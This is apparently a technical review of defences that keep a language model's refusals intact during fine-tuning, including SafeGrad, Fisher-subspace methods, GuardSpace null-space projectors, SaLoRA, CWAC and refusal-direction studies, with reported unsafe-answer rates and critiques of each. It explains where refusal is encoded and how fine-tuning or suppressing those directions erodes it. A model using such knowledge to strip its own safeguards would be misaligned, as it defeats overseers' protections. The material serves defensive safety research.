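### SafeGrad and the single direction

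Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use a simpler projection. They treat the safety gradient for the whole model as one long vector g and the task gradient as another, u. If their inner product is negative, they replace u with

u − (⟨u, g⟩/‖g‖²)g.

This removes one direction from the entire parameter space, which is just enough to cancel the first-order conflict. SafeGrad then adds the safety gradient to the update, so it trains on safety data as well as filtering the task data.

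Much of SafeGrad's success comes from its safety loss. Yi and colleagues replace the loss on a written refusal with the KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's on the safety examples. With ten safety examples, 31.5 percent of answers to harmful prompts were unsafe under the refusal loss and 4.6 percent under the KL loss. The refusal loss needed at least 100 examples to do comparably well. The KL loss uses the probabilities of all possible tokens, so each example provides more information. It also trains the model to keep its own wording instead of learning someone else's. However, it requires a second copy of the model in memory. SafeGrad used 27.7 gigabyte-hours of GPU memory with the KL loss and 14.4 with the refusal loss, compared with 7.3 for ordinary training.

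The projection seems to help too. On Gemma-3-4B with 20 percent harmful data, 54.1 percent of answers were unsafe after ordinary training and 32.7 percent when the training data included 100 refusal examples. With SafeGrad, 11.7 percent were unsafe using the refusal loss and 4.4 percent using the KL loss. Accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews stayed above 93 percent throughout. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the projection, because SafeGrad takes a safety step with every task step, while the mixed dataset gives refusals less weight. Yi and colleagues also do not report a run that uses the KL loss without the projection.

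SPF appears to work with one refusal example, while SafeGrad performed poorly with ten under the same kind of loss. The size of the restriction may explain the difference. SPF blocks ten output directions in each matrix for all inputs, so it can protect refusals on prompts quite unlike its example. SafeGrad blocks only one combination of weights, which depends on the inputs in its safety batch. However, the two papers used different models and data, and neither tested the other's projection.

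Results also differ on whether harmless data conflicts with safety. Zhang and colleagues found mostly negative cosine similarities between the safety gradient and the gradients for mathematics and database queries. Yi and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.02 for data with no harmful examples, falling steadily to −0.16 for entirely harmful data, and concluded that harmless data does not conflict with safety. Their default task was sentiment classification, which has very short answers, so the difference may come from the task. An average near zero can also hide individual steps that conflict.

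### Sensitivity instead of slope

The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at the first step, so SafeGrad has no direction to remove. As the weights θ move away from their starting values θ₀, the gradient becomes approximately F(θ − θ₀), where F is the Fisher information matrix. This matrix measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in the weights. Its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which a small step changes the outputs most, and some defences use them as the safety subspace.

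For a set of N prompts x with answers y, the empirical Fisher matrix is

F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p(y|x).

The Fisher matrix averages the outer product of each example's gradient with itself, so it can be nonzero even when the average gradient is zero. If two examples have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the average gradient is zero and gives no direction to protect, but the Fisher matrix is diag(1, 0), which marks the first direction as sensitive. Because a gradient and its negative produce the same matrix, it cannot be used to tell whether an update strengthens or weakens refusals.

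The empirical Fisher matrix only partly avoids the problem of small gradients. Suppose a model refuses with probability 0.99 and otherwise complies. The true Fisher matrix averages over both possible answers, and its value for the refusal score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The empirical version uses only the written refusal and gives 0.01² = 0.0001, about one hundredth as much. A well-learned refusal can therefore contribute almost nothing to the empirical matrix, just as it contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

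Size is another difficulty, since F has about 281 trillion entries for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Outside safety research, *Learning in the Fisher Subspace* (2026) approximates F with separate statistics for a layer's inputs and outputs, then initializes a LoRA adapter in the least sensitive directions. Safety methods have used other simplifications.

### A Fisher matrix from the task loss

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *AlignGuard-LoRA*, take the eigenvectors U with the largest eigenvalues of a Fisher matrix F and call them alignment-critical. They split the LoRA update ΔW into UUᵀΔW and the remainder, and penalise the first part during training instead of removing it. The penalty is larger for more sensitive directions. In their two-dimensional example, F is diag(9, 1), and an update (a, b) incurs a penalty of 9a² + b². Two further terms stabilise the remainder and discourage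 overlap between the parts.

However, they define F with the gradient of the task loss, not of a safety loss. Since UUᵀ multiplies ΔW from the left, the formula makes most sense if F is the average of GᵘGᵘᵀ. For a single example, the eigenvectors of GᵘGᵘᵀ are the left singular vectors of Gᵘ. The construction would then be close to SPF's, but with the user's data in place of the refusal.

Das and colleagues base the link to safety on an experiment with DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. They report that even small update components along the most sensitive directions significantly reduced the model's refusals. This is some evidence that those directions matter for safety, but a step in a sensitive direction changes the model's outputs more than an equal step elsewhere, so it might damage any ability. Comparing the loss of refusals with the loss of general knowledge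 along the same directions would help show whether the effect is specific to safety.

Das and colleagues tested AlignGuard-LoRA on a Llama 3 model but on no other model family. It reduced the loss of alignment by up to 50 percent compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with similar task performance. Its penalty is largest in directions where the task loss is steep, so part of the benefit could come from more cautious training in general.

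### A Fisher matrix from safety examples

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) builds the matrix F from 500 safety examples and uses it to protect a model that learns several subjects in turn. F covers only the parameters of the LoRA adapter. At rank 16, the adapter for one query matrix in Llama-2-7B has 131,072 parameters, but F has rank at most 500 because it is built from 500 examples. The method keeps enough eigenvectors of F to hold 90 percent of the total variance and removes the part of the task gradient that lies along them. An adaptive version restores some of the removed part in layers where F is small.

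About eight eigenvectors were enough on average, while a random subset of training data gave an almost flat spectrum. This comparison is closer to a control than anything in the SPF paper, because the safety set contains helpful answers to harmless prompts as well as refusals, but it doesn't match the two sets for length or wording. Differences in gradient length could also produce a low rank. Even if all 500 gradients were perpendicular, eight that were 25 times as long as the rest would account for 91 percent of the variance.

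In LoRA, the gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix. Standard training starts with B at zero, so the gradient for A is also zero, and a Fisher matrix computed at that point contains only directions for B. The first subspace therefore leaves changes to A unrestricted until the matrix is recomputed.

Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical questions, then legal tasks, then code, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful prompts, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The table shows averages over five training runs.

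| Method | Safety score | Score on the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 61.3 | 57.8 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| Fisher projection, strict | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Fisher projection, adaptive | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Full SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

The full method adds a KL penalty on safety prompts and a short period of safety training if refusals fall too far, but most of the improvement comes from the projection alone. Eight random directions out of 131,072 would contain about 0.006 percent of a gradient's squared norm, so shrinking the gradient cannot plausibly explain a 36-point gain. The choice of directions must matter. The experiment does not show whether they need to come from safety examples, because it includes no projection off sensitive directions from ordinary data.

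The adaptive projection removes less than the strict one but gave a higher safety score, which would be surprising if every update in the subspace harmed safety. The strict projection may also remove updates that strengthen safety, since the two kinds can't be told apart from a Fisher matrix. The paper doesn't explain the result.

The subspace changed only moderately during training. The average cosine similarity between its directions before the first subject and after the third was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. Some of this similarity comes from the method itself, since Guo, Wu and Yiu merge the old directions with newly computed ones after each subject. But the merged subspace kept about eight directions at the 90 percent threshold, which is possible only if the old and new sets had an average cosine of roughly 0.8 or more. The change still affected safety, since keeping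 the first subspace throughout lowered the final safety score from 85.2 to 80.1.

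## Input activations on harmful prompts

A defender can also build a safety subspace from the inputs that a layer receives on harmful prompts. The aligned model already refuses these prompts, so the aim is to let fine-tuning change the layer only in ways that leave its outputs on them as they were. Let X be the matrix whose columns are the layer's input vectors on a set of harmful prompts, one column for each token. The layer outputs WX before fine-tuning and (W + ΔW)X afterwards, so its outputs stay the same if

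ΔWX = 0.

This is removal on the input side, so the projector multiplies ΔW from the right.

### From the covariance to the projector

X can have tens of thousands of columns, so these methods work with C = XXᵀ, which has one row and one column per input dimension however many prompts there are. Papers call C a covariance matrix, although it is computed without subtracting the mean. This C is unrelated to the one in Safe LoRA.

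C can replace X because ΔWX = 0 exactly when ΔWC = 0. If ΔWX = 0, then ΔWC = ΔWXXᵀ = 0. Conversely, if ΔWC = 0, then ΔWCΔWᵀ = 0. The diagonal entries of that matrix add up to ‖ΔWX‖²_F, so ΔWX = 0.

The next step is to decompose C as QΛQᵀ, where the columns qᵢ of Q are perpendicular unit eigenvectors and Λ holds their eigenvalues λᵢ. Each eigenvalue satisfies

λᵢ = qᵢᵀCqᵢ = ‖Xᵀqᵢ‖²,

which is the total squared length of the inputs along qᵢ. An eigenvalue of zero therefore marks a direction that none of the inputs use. If Q̂ contains only the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, the projector is P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ. Then PX = 0, so (ΔWP)X = 0 for any update ΔW.

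For example, suppose the harmful prompts produce the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0). Both lie along the direction (1, 1, 0), whose eigenvalue is 10. If one row of ΔW is (3, 1, 2), projection removes (2, 2, 0) from it and leaves (1, −1, 2). The new row gives zero on both harmful inputs. On a harmless input of (1, 0, 1), it gives 3, compared with 5 before projection.

### GuardSpace

GuardSpace (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026; not the Zhang who led the work on SPF) builds this projector into a LoRA adapter. The layer computes (W′ + BAP)x, where W′ is W minus the initial value of BAP, so the model at first behaves exactly as before. Because P is part of the layer, the update stays in the null space however A and B change during training.

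GuardSpace also changes the adapter's initialization. It computes the singular value decomposition WC = UΣVᵀ and multiplies by C⁻¹ to write W as a sum of components σᵢuᵢ(vᵢᵀC⁻¹). If C has no inverse, the method first adds positive values to its diagonal. Zhang and colleagues call the components with large singular values safety-relevant and freeze them. The 128 components with the smallest singular values, which they call safety-irrelevant, become the initial B and A.

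Each component of this split simplifies to uᵢuᵢᵀW because uᵢᵀWC = σᵢvᵢᵀ, although the paper does not give this form. The adapter therefore starts from the part of W that maps to the 128 output directions with the weakest response to harmful prompts. The split acts on the output side, unlike the projector, which acts on the input side. The split sets only the starting point, because training can turn the columns of B towards any output direction.

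In the main experiments, each training set had 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. Zhang and colleagues used 520 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, for the split and another 520 for the projector. They say the second set came from RealToxicityPrompts, but their citation and link lead to SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. A classifier judged the answers to harmful prompts from a third dataset, BeaverTails. The table gives percentages for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The four tasks are sentiment classification, news classification, school mathematics and dialogue summaries.

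| Method | Unsafe answers, mathematics | Accuracy, mathematics | Unsafe answers, four tasks | Task score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4 | 13.0 | 4.4 | 34.6 |
| LoRA | 56.0 | 23.8 | 43.1 | 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0 | 23.6 | 17.8 | 60.4 |
| AsFT | 14.4 | 26.0 | 8.1 | 62.8 |
| SABT | 4.0 | 21.8 | 7.8 | 60.7 |
| GuardSpace | 3.6 | 28.0 | 2.7 | 64.4 |

The abstract compares GuardSpace with AsFT on mathematics, but SABT's results there are closer to GuardSpace's. SABT trains on examples of recovering from a harmful opening and limits how much the first few tokens of an answer can change. Almost all the single-task percentages of unsafe answers are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 test prompts. If so, GuardSpace and SABT differed by one unsafe answer on mathematics. GuardSpace's advantage in accuracy is larger, but some of it may come from extra capacity, since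 its adapters had rank 128, while the LoRA baseline and most of the defences used rank 8.

The safety results also held for Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training on mathematics, these models gave unsafe answers 53.5 percent of the time on average with LoRA, 13.2 percent with AsFT, 11.7 percent with Safe LoRA and 7.6 percent with GuardSpace. On Llama-2, as the share of harmful training data rose from 0 to 20 percent, unsafe answers rose from 8.8 to 60.0 percent with LoRA but stayed between 1.2 and 3.6 percent with GuardSpace.

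Nearly all of the protection comes from the projector. After training on mathematics, 52.0 percent of answers were unsafe without it, compared with 5.2 percent with the projector and an ordinary zero initialization for the adapter.

A comparison with a random projector provides limited support for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the null space itself provides the protection. ASR was close to 100 percent in every epoch with the random projector, but it stayed low for about the first six epochs with no projector at all. A random orthogonal projector only restricts the adapter, so it should not make the model unsafe so much faster than no restriction. The random matrix may have damaged the model in some other way. A better control would use a random orthogonal projector of the same rank as P and confirm that the model was still safe before training.

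### How small an eigenvalue must be

The derivation requires eigenvalues of exactly zero, which are rare with real prompts. If 520 prompts have 20 tokens each, X has 10,400 columns, while the query matrix in Llama-2-7B takes inputs with 4,096 dimensions. The columns then normally span the whole input space, in which case every eigenvalue is positive, P is zero, and the adapter can't learn anything.

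GuardSpace's adapters did learn, so the method must in practice keep some directions with small positive eigenvalues. The paper's text specifies eigenvalues of zero, but its diagram shows them as approximately zero. Zhang and colleagues report neither a cutoff nor the number of directions they kept.

If the projector keeps every direction with an eigenvalue of at most τ, the change in the layer's outputs on the harmful prompts satisfies

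‖ΔWPX‖²_F = Σ λᵢ‖ΔWqᵢ‖² ≤ τ‖ΔW‖²_F,

where the sum runs over the kept directions. A smaller τ gives better protection but leaves fewer directions for learning the task. The bound also grows with the size of the update, so a cutoff that is safe for a short training run may let through too much in a longer one.

The right cutoff also depends on the amount of data. C sums the contributions of all tokens without dividing by their number, so including every prompt twice doubles every eigenvalue. The same τ then keeps fewer directions, although the prompts contain no new information. Dividing C by the number of tokens would fix this.

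One of GuardSpace's results suggests that the projector does not block all change. Unsafe answers stayed low with adapters of rank 128 to 512 but rose sharply at rank 1,024. An exact projector would protect the prompts in X at any adapter rank, because BAPX would always be zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the largest adapter includes safety-relevant parts of W. But when they deleted the 1,024 smallest components from the model, ASR did not exceed 5.15 percent. It seems more likely that the largest adapter changed outputs through the kept directions, or on harmful prompts that were not in X.

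### Harmful prompts outside the set

For a harmful input x outside the set of chosen prompts, the update changes the layer's output by ΔWPx. This change is zero only if x lies within the directions that P blocks, so protection depends on how well the chosen prompts represent other harmful prompts.

A few hundred prompts seem to be enough for ordinary harmful requests. After Llama-2 was trained on mathematics, 24.8 percent of its answers were unsafe when the projector was built from 120 harmful prompts, compared with 4.4 percent when it was built from 220. Larger sets of up to 520 prompts gave between 3.6 and 5.2 percent. Accuracy in mathematics stayed between 26.8 and 28.2 percent throughout. Building the projector from a different collection of harmful prompts made only a small difference.

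Zhang and colleagues also built the projector from 520 ToxiGen prompts about gender, race and religion, then tested the model on 340 prompts about a new subject, disability. The model answered 0.59 percent of these unsafely, the same share as before fine-tuning, compared with 34.41 percent for LoRA. All the prompts came from one dataset about social groups, so the result shows transfer between subjects but provides little evidence about requests in an unfamiliar form.

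On HEx-PHI, GuardSpace did worse than AsFT on one measure and better on the other. The classifier labelled 18.8 percent of GuardSpace's answers unsafe, against 12.7 percent for AsFT and 15.2 percent for the original model. GuardSpace's ASR was 3.3 percent, against 13.6 percent for AsFT.

X also appears to leave out most of the model's answer, since Zhang and colleagues describe running the model on harmful prompts without the refusals that follow. Even if the constraint held exactly in every trained layer, it would guarantee only that the probabilities for the first token of the answer stay the same. From the second token onwards, the model also processes its own answer, whose input activations are not in X. This gap may have done little harm in the tests because a model that begins with a refusal usually continues with one. Including safe answers in X would close part of the gap.

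### When the inputs themselves change

The projector protects a layer's outputs for the inputs it received before fine-tuning. If training changes earlier layers, the same harmful prompt can produce a different input. Let h be the original input and Δh the change. Leaving aside the activation function, the output changes by

WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh.

The null-space constraint makes the middle term zero but does not control the other two.

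For prompts in X, there would be no input changes to control if every trained matrix had an exact projector. The first matrix would give the same outputs as before training, so the next would receive the same inputs, and so on through the network. Inputs shift when the cutoff allows small changes, when a prompt is not in X, or when training changes matrices that have no projector.

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar decomposition to argue that constraining weights alone is not enough. Its method, CWAC, is designed for full fine-tuning and has two parts.

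- **The weight constraint** applies to the down-projection matrices, which produce the output of each feed-forward block. CWAC builds the projector from the inputs to these matrices on harmful prompts, keeps eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a threshold, and multiplies the gradient by the projector from the right. The paper does not give the threshold.
- **The activation constraint** uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state with a few active features out of a large number. CWAC selects 100 features linked to safety and adds a penalty to the loss when their values on harmful prompts move away from those of the original model.

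Peng and colleagues tested each part separately. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged across the sentiment, news and mathematics training tasks. These averages are calculated from the single-task results because two of the averages printed in the paper do not match those results.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Weight constraint only | Activation constraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
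| Llama-2-7B | 50.2 | 14.5 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 17.1 | 19.7 | 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8 | 19.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 10.1 |

The weight constraint alone worked better than the activation constraint alone on all four models. Adding the activation constraint to the weight constraint helped on three of them, though only slightly on Llama-2. On Mistral, it raised the share of unsafe answers from 19.2 to 23.8 percent, which contradicts the paper's claim that neither constraint alone matches the full method on any model.

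The experiment also doesn't rule out that a null-space constraint on every trained matrix would be enough. CWAC leaves the attention matrices and the other feed-forward matrices free to change, so the inputs to the protected matrices can shift even for prompts in X. Like SPF, CWAC projects the gradient before AdamW rescales it, so the final update may leave the null space. GuardSpace avoids both problems if every matrix it trains has a projector.

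The accuracy figures warrant some caution. In this ablation, Llama-2-7B solved 68.5 percent of the mathematics problems after ordinary training, compared with 23.8 percent after LoRA in the GuardSpace paper. Peng and colleagues trained all the weights on more examples, but that may not explain such a large gap.

### SaLoRA and the output side

SaLoRA, by Li and colleagues, also starts from harmful prompts but builds its subspace from the layer's outputs. The method uses about 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench together with safe answers. It computes WX for their input vectors, takes the 32 left singular vectors with the largest singular values as the columns of U, and fixes the matrix I − UUᵀ. During fine-tuning, this matrix multiplies the adapter from the left:

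ΔW = (I − UUᵀ)BA.

The adapter therefore cannot write to the 32 output directions that are strongest on harmful prompts. But it can still change the layer's outputs on those prompts in any other direction, and GuardSpace's input-side projector is meant to prevent such changes.

Li and colleagues chose this design after training a linear classifier on the original model's hidden states to distinguish harmful prompts paired with safe answers from harmless examples. The classifier's accuracy fell by more than 10 percent in each layer after LoRA fine-tuning but changed little after SaLoRA.

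They then trained four models on Alpaca for one epoch. Llama-Guard judged the models' answers to the 30 percent of AdvBench prompts not used to build the subspace. The figures below are percentages of unsafe answers for adapters of rank 16.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 | 2.9 |
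| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

General shrinking is an unlikely explanation, since 32 of 4,096 directions would contain only about 0.8 percent of an unrelated update's squared norm. Both sets of prompts came from AdvBench, but SaLoRA also reduced Llama-2's rate of unsafe answers on another benchmark, JailbreakBench, from 37 percent to between 1 and 5 percent, depending on the number of protected directions. Protecting 64 directions gave slightly better safety than protecting 16 or 32.

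The restriction makes learning harder. Li and colleagues offset this by initializing the adapter from strong directions of W, adjusted using the user's training data. On commonsense questions, Llama-2 with a rank-16 adapter averaged 62.9 percent using SaLoRA and 59.2 percent using LoRA. Without this initialization, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA.

Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce SaLoRA's advantage. In their setting, it did worse than every baseline they reported, so they left it out of their comparison and gave no figures for it. Their default training data included harmful examples, whereas Li and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary instruction and commonsense data. SaLoRA may work less well with harmful training data because it still allows many changes to the outputs on harmful prompts.

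### Ordinary language in harmful prompts

Harmful prompts share the chat template and most of their words with ordinary requests, and all of these tokens contribute to C. Directions with large eigenvalues may therefore represent the template, grammar or common words, and C does not distinguish them from directions that matter for refusing.

The models in these experiments process text from left to right, so any template tokens before the user's message produce the same inputs whether the request is harmful or not. Blocking weight changes from acting on those inputs therefore preserves how the model processes these tokens in every conversation. Inputs at later tokens depend on the request, but they can still be similar for harmful and harmless requests.

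GuardSpace's results on general knowledge fit this account. Llama-2 scored 46.1 percent on MMLU before fine-tuning, 42.5 percent after LoRA training on sentiment classification, and 45.8 percent after the same training with GuardSpace. If the projector protected only refusals, it is unclear why it would also preserve answers about history or science. The comparison is not conclusive, because the adapters also differed in rank and starting point.

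SaLoRA's theory assumes a similar overlap, in which harmless prompts also activate the weights responsible for safety. Li and colleagues use this assumption to show that training on harmless data disturbs those weights. If the assumption is right, the layer's inputs or outputs on harmful prompts cannot be specific to safety.

This mixture makes it harder for the model to learn useful tasks. GuardSpace's adapter acts only on Px, the part of an input outside the blocked directions. If 90 percent of a harmless input's squared length lies in those directions, Px has about 32 percent of the input's length, so an update may need to be about three times as large to have the same effect. By the bound above, a larger update can also cause larger changes on harmful prompts.

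A null-space constraint also preserves the model's mistakes on harmful-looking prompts. When asked how to be a grinch at Christmas, the GuardSpace model refused and gave a short lecture on kindness. Zhang and colleagues present this as a success because the classifier marked the answer harmless, but many users would consider the refusal unnecessary. They also report that the method does not cause over-refusal, but their three examples don't test this because some refusal is appropriate in each, including one about spying on a partner's text messages.

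GuardSpace, SaLoRA and CWAC all omit the most direct control, a subspace built from harmless prompts of similar length and format. Comparing how well this subspace and the one built from harmful prompts protect refusals would show how much, if anything, the harmful content adds. A method can also use harmless prompts to build the safety subspace itself, for example by subtracting their mean activation from that of the harmful prompts.

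## Contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts

Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones can remove much of the ordinary language and formatting that a subspace built from harmful prompts alone would contain. In the simplest version, the defender runs the model on both sets, records the hidden state at one layer and one token position, and subtracts the averages:

d = μ_H − μ_B,

where μ_H is the mean for the harmful prompts and μ_B the mean for the harmless ones. Dividing d by its length gives a unit vector r, the difference-of-means direction.

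In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed candidate directions at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction, then chose the one with the strongest effect on refusals and the fewest side effects.

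### What subtraction cancels and what it leaves

In a simplified example, a hidden state has three coordinates, which represent the chat template, phrasing and harmfulness. If the harmful prompts average (5, 2, 1) and the harmless ones average (5, 0, 0), their difference d is (0, 2, 1). The template cancels, but phrasing makes up 80 percent of the squared length of d. If the harmless prompts had the same phrasing as the harmful ones, they would average (5, 2, 0), and d would be (0, 0, 1).

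Subtraction cancels whatever is equal on average in the two sets, even if it varies from prompt to prompt. It leaves any average difference in topic, style or length, as well as harmfulness. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from four safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, so the sets probably differed in several of these ways. The language of the prompts seems to matter less. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses the same subtraction and concludes that the direction carries over between languages.

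In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show how much a contrast between unmatched prompts can capture besides harmfulness. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts using the hidden state of the last token. Accuracy exceeded 98 percent on new prompts from the same datasets. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. In another version, GPT-4o also rephrased these harmless prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent for classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

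| Model | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites, same structure | Harmless rewrites, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The classifier for Llama labelled 79.4 percent of the structure-preserving rewrites as harmful. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 percent on the original datasets, so the harmful and harmless prompts in those datasets are easy to separate without any notion of harm.

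These classifiers learn from the same kind of contrast as difference-of-means directions, though the methods differ. The results show that a classifier can work without information about harmfulness when phrasing separates the two sets equally well. The hidden states may still contain that information.

### Matched prompts

A matched pair consists of a harmful prompt and a harmless one with the same structure, length and, as far as possible, topic. Pairing does not change the subtraction itself, because the average of the pairwise differences equals the difference of the averages:

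(1/N) Σ (hᵢ − bᵢ) = μ_H − μ_B.

The contrast improves when the harmless prompts differ from the harmful ones in little besides harm. Matching prompts in pairs also reduces random error, because whatever the two prompts in a pair share cancels within that pair instead of only on average. The pairing matters even more if a method applies a singular value decomposition to the individual differences, because pairing the same prompts differently would give different singular vectors.

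*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) studies a narrower contrast, between a statement that the model refuses and a matched version that first asks about the same proposition and then affirms it. The researchers centred the hidden states within each matched set to remove what its members have in common. They estimated each condition's average from the other half of the scenes, so that no prompt helped define the direction used to judge it. In 13 selected cases, the model refused the statement but not the version that asked first. Restoring the remaining internal difference brought back refusal in 12 of them. This is good evidence that the difference affects refusal, but only for a small set of cases chosen because they showed the mismatch.

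### Harmfulness and refusal

Even when the prompts are perfectly matched, d can represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or both, because an aligned model usually refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by comparing hidden states at two token positions in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models. They used harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. The hidden states grouped mainly by harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction, and mainly by refusal at the last token of the template, just before the answer. On Llama-2, the directions from the two positions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

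To test what each direction does, researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, so answering "No" meant the model judged it harmless. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request pushed the model towards answering "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's judgement of the request, whereas the refusal direction mostly made words of refusal more likely.

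The choice of token matters for a defence because fine-tuning may not damage both signals equally. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples until they accepted harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal hardly changed. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' evidence that recognition survives fine-tuning. A subspace taken from the end of the instruction might therefore protect a signal that fine-tuning hardly changes anyway.

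### Why one direction is too few

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared one model before and after extra safety training, rather than two sets of prompts. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past refusals, and fitted a linear map from each layer's hidden states before training to the same layer's hidden states after training. If the map is x → Mx + b, the singular value decomposition of M − I gives the main components of the change.

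One dominant component predicted refusal well in the later layers. Smaller components responded to features of particular jailbreaks. In layer 14, one responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT. Suppressing a third affected the model's refusal of one family of jailbreaks but not its handling of the others. This is stronger evidence that a component has a separate role than a correlation with certain words.

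Pan and colleagues also searched the first 100 components in each layer for the best predictor of refusal. The best component was nearly as accurate as the ordinary refusal direction, although the two were almost perpendicular. Choosing the best of 100 makes a chance match more likely, but the same search among components of the trained model's activations failed, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

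The components describe only what the extra training added. Pan and colleagues note that a feature the model already had, such as recognising toxic content, might not appear among them. Their method uses the right singular vectors of M − I, which show the hidden states that trigger a change. A defender who wanted to restrict what layers write would need the left singular vectors, which show where the change moves the state.

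In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find directions that control refusal, with a penalty for changing the answers on harmless prompts. They then extended the search to cones. A cone with basis vectors b₁ to b_k contains every combination Σλᵢbᵢ with every λᵢ ≥ 0. This restriction matters because −b₁ would weaken refusal where b₁ strengthens it.

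They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. To check that each whole cone controlled refusal, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured their effects. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones. A projector can protect the space a cone spans, but that space also includes combinations of the cone's basis directions with negative coefficients.

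In the same experiments, intervening on the difference-of-means direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by an average of 5.6 points across seven models. The optimised directions lowered them by 3.1 points. Part of the difference-of-means direction therefore affects truthfulness and isn't needed to control refusal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found that suppressing one refusal direction weakened another in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular. They therefore searched for directions that left each other's expression unchanged throughout the network, and found several that still influenced refusal. However, they optimised all the directions on the same target answers, which may have limited how different the mechanisms they found could be.

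*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions were geometrically distinct, and those for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals caused by missing abilities. But steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that the directions share, plus others that shape the style of the refusal. Counting distinct directions therefore does not reveal how many distinct safety mechanisms a model has.

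### From a direction to a restriction on weights

Turning a direction in activations into a restriction on weight updates relies on the residual stream, the running hidden state to which each block adds its result. Some matrices write to this stream, including the attention output matrix and the final matrix of each feed-forward block. Others read from it, including the query, key and value matrices. The unit direction r restricts updates to the writing matrices on their output side and updates to the reading matrices on their input side.

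For a matrix that writes to the residual stream, the defender replaces ΔW with (I − rrᵀ)ΔW. Since rᵀ(I − rrᵀ) = 0, the update adds nothing along r for any input. But the original weights can still write a different amount along r if fine-tuning an earlier layer changes their input. For example, if they write a − b along r for the input (a, b), changing the input from (3, 1) to (2, 2) reduces the amount from 2 to 0, even though the update to this matrix satisfies the restriction.

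For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, the defender replaces ΔW with ΔW(I − rrᵀ), so the update ignores the input's component along r. The update can still act on the rest of a harmful prompt's hidden state, so the layer's output on that prompt may change. A null-space constraint is stricter because it blocks all the directions that the chosen harmful inputs span.

Many models also normalise the hidden state before multiplying it by a weight matrix. They rescale the whole vector and multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. These factors can change the direction of r, so the defender should compute the means after normalisation or apply the same factors to r.

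Applying the projection to the wrong side of ΔW may not cause an error. The query matrix in Llama-2-7B is square, so (I − rrᵀ)ΔW can be computed. But the matrix outputs queries for the attention heads, not coordinates of the residual stream, so r has no meaning there. The value matrix in Llama-3-8B is not square, so the same mistake would cause an error.

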